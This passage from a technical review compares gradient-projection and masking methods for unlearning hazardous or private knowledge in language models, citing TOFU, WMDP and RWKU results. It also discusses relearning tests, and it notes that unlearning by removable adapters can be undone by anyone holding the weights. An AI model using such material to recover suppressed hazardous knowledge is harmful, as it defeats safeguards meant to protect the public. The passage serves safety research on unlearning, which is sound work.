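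The angle between the raw gradients predicted the damage poorly. It was wider under PCGrad (121 degrees) than under the plain sum (114 degrees), but the PCGrad model kept more of its MMLU score. The direction of the combined update better predicts the order of the MMLU scores.

Applying PCGrad to each module of the network separately, as Xiao and colleagues did, also helps, because it prevents an improvement in one module from hiding harm in another. For gradient ascent on biology, MMLU was 53.0% with separate projections and 51.0% with a single projection for the whole model, at nearly equal forgetting.

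### Protecting each retain example

A single average retain gradient can hide conflicts with individual examples. Suppose a batch has 32 retain examples whose gradients are perpendicular to each other and equal in length, and the forget gradient has a cosine of −0.1 with half of them and +0.1 with the other half. The forget gradient is then perpendicular to their average, so PCGrad and GRU leave it unchanged, even though the step harms 16 of the examples.

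*Geometric-Disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the part of the forget gradient that lies in the span of the retain examples' gradients. In the example, this removes 32 × 0.01 = 32% of the forget gradient's squared length and leaves all 32 retain losses unchanged to first order. Some of what is removed would have helped retention, because the projection removes components that agree with the retain gradients as well as those that conflict with them. The method then adds the retain gradient to the update.

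Zhou and colleagues define perpendicularity using the optimiser's scaling of the weights, which deals with the problem that AdamW causes for GRU. They also prove how small a step must be for the retain loss to fall. If the projected forget gradient and the retain gradient have equal lengths, a learning rate below 1/L is enough, where L is an upper limit on the curvature of the retain loss.

Their TOFU experiments give some direct evidence that conflict limits forgetting. They measured extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer from a short opening. With SimNPO on the 1% task and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the projection lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.310 to 0.118. A model that had never seen the authors in that set scored 0.065. Extraction strength on the retain set stayed at 0.83 and general ability at 0.63, so the model forgot much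 more without losing capability.

The effect was inconsistent. Across eight base methods and three forget-set sizes on the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, extraction strength on the forget set fell in 23 of 48 comparisons, rose in 17 and stayed the same in 8. The large falls came mostly from SimNPO and SatImp, two losses that had left a lot of the target text extractable. Most of the other methods already had low scores, so they had little room to improve.

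On WMDP cybersecurity, Zhou and colleagues report that the projection lowered accuracy by 0.36%. This matches the relative change for SimNPO, whose accuracy fell from 41.92% to 41.77%, a difference of 0.15 percentage points, or three questions out of 1,987. SimNPO had barely unlearned the topic without the projection, since the original model scored 44.53%. The projection weakened forgetting with NPO, raising accuracy from 34.57% to 36.68%.

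The most informative WMDP result comes from a weighted form of gradient ascent. Without projection, it left the model at 24.6% on cybersecurity and 25.5% on MMLU, both close to guessing. With projection, the scores were 38.2% and 55.0%. Projection prevented general damage to the model but also undid most of the apparent forgetting, so much of that forgetting had been part of the damage.

### MUDMAN

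MUDMAN provides stronger evidence about durable forgetting, because Sondej and colleagues limited the loss of capability and scored each model only after retraining. The method keeps a copy of the model, called the adversary, which it trains to recover the topic:

1. At regular intervals, replace the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retain text, add it to a running average, and take a training step on the main model with that average.
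3. Train the adversary for one step on forget text, so that it gets better at the topic.
4. Compute the forget gradient at the adversary's weights and divide it by its length.
5. Set to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of the running average.
6. Use the remaining entries to update the main model.

The adversary is used because unlearning makes some circuits inactive. Sondej and colleagues suggest that training the adversary on the topic switches these circuits back on, so that the gradient includes them again. Dividing by the length in step 4 keeps unlearning from slowing down late in the run, when the gradients shrink.

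The sign mask in step 5 is stricter than a projection. If the entries of the two gradients behave like draws from a normal distribution and the gradients are 120 degrees apart, the mask removes two thirds of the forget gradient's entries and keeps about 20% of its squared length, while a projection keeps 75%. The mask removes half the entries even when the gradients are perpendicular. But it ensures that no weight moves against the average retain gradient, and the step lowers the retain loss slightly instead of leaving it unchanged.

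When MUDMAN masks an entry of the unlearning update, it leaves that entry at zero, whereas SAGO replaces it with the retain gradient's entry. MUDMAN trains on retain text in a separate step, which can still undo some forgetting at the masked weights.

Sondej and colleagues unlearned Python coding and hazardous biology from models with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. After relearning, MUDMAN did 40% better than their adapted version of TAR, an earlier method that also trains against an adversary. The 40% must be relative, because the control model scored 43.5% on the biology questions, only 18.5 points above chance. When they switched off one component at a time, the mask accounted for most of the advantage over TAR. The adversary and the normalisation both helped on biology, but not in every setting on the Python task.

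The interference account predicts this, because an unmasked update soon uses up the permitted loss of capability, and unlearning then has to stop or proceed more gently. But masking also changes fewer weights at each step. Comparing it with a random mask of the same size, rather than with no mask, would separate that effect from the removal of conflict.

The results also don't show that the knowledge was removed. Sondej and colleagues trained only the first matrix of each MLP block, which controls whether neurons activate. They think this works because retraining can't easily make a neuron activate again once it has stopped. If so, the neuron's outgoing weights may still encode the knowledge, and the method would be an especially durable form of suppression. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't settle this, and suggest retraining on some facts and testing on others, as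 Deeb and Roger did.

### Editing along directions that retain text doesn't use

A projection can also act on activations, as KUDA's does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, insert an extra matrix, or adapter, after the MLP blocks in several middle layers. The adapter starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and their method, UUE, calculates a change E for it:

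1. Run retain text through the model and collect the MLP outputs at each chosen layer.
2. Find the directions in which those outputs have almost no strength, using a threshold γ.
3. For each forget example, use gradient descent to find a small shift in the activation that makes the original answer more likely.
4. Take the negative of the shifted activation as the target.
5. Solve directly for the E that moves forget activations nearest to their targets, subject to a penalty on its size. E may respond only to the directions found in step 2.

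The last step has an exact formula, so UUE needs no sequence of gradient updates in which forgetting and retaining could conflict. The restriction also guarantees that the total change in the retain activations is at most √γ times the size of E.

Removing the projection worsened both general ability and the TOFU forgetting score. On WMDP, with Wikitext as the retain set, UUE removed 70% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance score on biology and 55% on cybersecurity. It also removed 34% of the above-chance score on MMLU topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, so even with the projection, UUE considerably damaged knowledge close to the target.

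UUE's reported advantage over RMU on Yi-34B is doubtful. Wang, Liu and colleagues give accuracies of 45.2% for UUE and 51.2% for RMU on the biology questions. Their RMU scores on cybersecurity and MMLU, 29.0% and 70.6%, match those Li and colleagues originally published, but Li and colleagues reported 30.7% for RMU on biology. If that figure is right, RMU lowered biology accuracy far more than UUE did.

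UUE is also suppression by design, because the original weights stay frozen and deleting the adapters restores the original model. This lets a hosted service switch unlearning on and off, but anyone with the weights could also switch it off.

### Better trade-offs without removing conflict

Choi and colleagues instead propose spectral updates, which work on the ordinary summed gradient and project nothing out. On Zephyr-7B with gradient difference, replacing AdamW with SOAP lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 27.9% on biology and from 25.7% to 24.7% on cybersecurity, while raising MMLU from 45.3% to 50.8%. A better optimiser can evidently improve both forgetting and retention even when their gradients still conflict.

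There was a similar benefit on RWKU, a benchmark about real famous people. With RMU, the score for knowledge of the people to be forgotten fell from 0.104 to 0.092, and the score for closely related knowledge rose from 0.456 to 0.588. With NPO, the model forgot much more under SOAP but lost a little of the related knowledge.

Choi and colleagues also compared where SOAP and AdamW changed the model during RMU. SOAP made larger changes than AdamW in the early and middle layers, where the forget and retain gradients disagreed most. It also moved activations on forget text further than AdamW did, while activations on retain text moved about as far with either optimiser. Disagreement between gradients is therefore not always a reason to leave a layer unchanged.

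### Protection estimated from a sample

All the projection methods protect directions that they estimate from some retain text. Suppose that a measured retain gradient consists of the true gradient plus random noise, and that the noise is perpendicular to both the true gradient and the forget gradient. Projecting the forget gradient off the measured one then removes only part of the harm:

share of harm removed = |true retain gradient|² / |measured retain gradient|²

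The projection removes half of the harm if noise makes up half of the measured gradient's squared length, and only a tenth if noise makes up 90%.

GRU reduces the noise with a running average that gives each new batch a weight of γ (a different constant from UUE's threshold γ). With γ at 0.1 and independent noise in each batch, the average cuts the noise's squared length by a factor of 19. The share of harm removed in the 90% case then rises from 10% to about 68%. A smaller γ reduces the noise further but makes the average more out of date, since the gradient changes as the model does. MUDMAN uses a running average for the same purpose.

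Averaging can't protect knowledge the developer wants to keep if the retain text leaves it out. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that TOFU's retained authors don't represent a model's knowledge of science or the humanities. When there is no retain data, they propose protecting the rest of the forget set while removing each item, so that each change affects only what is specific to that item. This worked better than the other methods they tried without retain data. On the 10% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.47 on general ability, compared with 0.29 for NPO and 0.61 for a retrained model.

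Wang, Liu and colleagues varied the amount of Wikitext in their retain set for TOFU. A moderate reduction made little difference, but a large one harmed general ability and barely changed forgetting, so a developer who checked only the forgetting score would have missed the harm.

Knowledge close to the target remains the hardest to protect. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on RWKU, the original model scored 85.1 on knowledge related to the people it had to forget. With SimNPO, the score was 44.9 under the plain sum, 53.5 with PCGrad and 56.9 with SAGO. Even with SAGO, the score fell by a third from the original, and both rules left slightly more of the target knowledge than the plain sum did.

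### When the overlap is the knowledge

A strict projection can also block forgetting. If the forget and retain gradients point in exactly opposite directions, g_f′ is zero and GRU stops. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest drawing another batch when this happens, but that helps only if the overlap is specific to the original batch. Similarly, UUE's adapter can't change the forget activations if they have no component in the permitted directions.

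Partial overlap is more likely. In Sondej and Yang's example, the update for unlearning the capital of France had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for the capital of Spain. Projecting out the Spanish update leaves 1 − 0.84², or 29%, of the original fall in the forget loss. If the updates for ten other capitals all overlap this much with the French one and with each other, projecting out all ten leaves 18%. As the number of capitals grows, the figure approaches 16%, which is the part specific to France.

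Whether that is a loss depends on what the shared part does. If it holds only grammar and the general habit of answering, leaving it alone is right, and removal has to happen in the small remaining part. CIR relies on this idea when it filters out whatever the forget texts have in common. But if the shared part holds the hazardous skill, as it might when attackers and defenders use the same methods, a strict projection protects what the developer wanted to remove.

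Developers can loosen the restriction, as KUDA and UUE do, by allowing changes along directions that retain text uses only weakly. On the 1% TOFU task with Phi-1.5, a threshold ten times stricter made UUE forget slightly less, raising word overlap with the correct answers from 0.318 to 0.332. A threshold ten times looser barely improved forgetting and lowered general ability from 0.520 to 0.504. KUDA's projection helped with its own forget loss but not with RMU's, so the best setting may also depend on the loss.

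### Which methods faced a relearning test

Only some of the papers retrained their models in the main experiments to see whether the forgotten knowledge came back:

| Method | Relearning test | Retraining text |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | No | |
| SAGO, and PCGrad for unlearning | No | |
| Geometric disentanglement | No | |
| KUDA | No | |
| UUE | No | |
| Spectral Saliency | No | |
| Spectral updates | Yes | A random tenth of the TOFU forget set |
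| MUDMAN | Yes | General text on the unlearned topic |
| CIR | Yes | Other facts from the same field |

In Choi and colleagues' test, models unlearned with spectral updates resisted relearning better than those unlearned with AdamW. When spectral updates were combined with NPO, the model stayed close to one trained without the forgotten authors. Spectral updates don't remove conflict, so the result shows that some resistance to relearning can come from the optimiser.

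The most direct test of the interference account would apply a single forget loss with and without projection off the retain gradient. It would hold the loss of capability equal for both models, then retrain them on one group of facts and test them on another. None of the main experiments in these papers does all of this. MUDMAN's ablation limits capability loss equally but doesn't use separate facts for retraining and testing. CIR's ablation does both, but its filter removes what the forget texts share, whether or not that part opposes the retain gradient.
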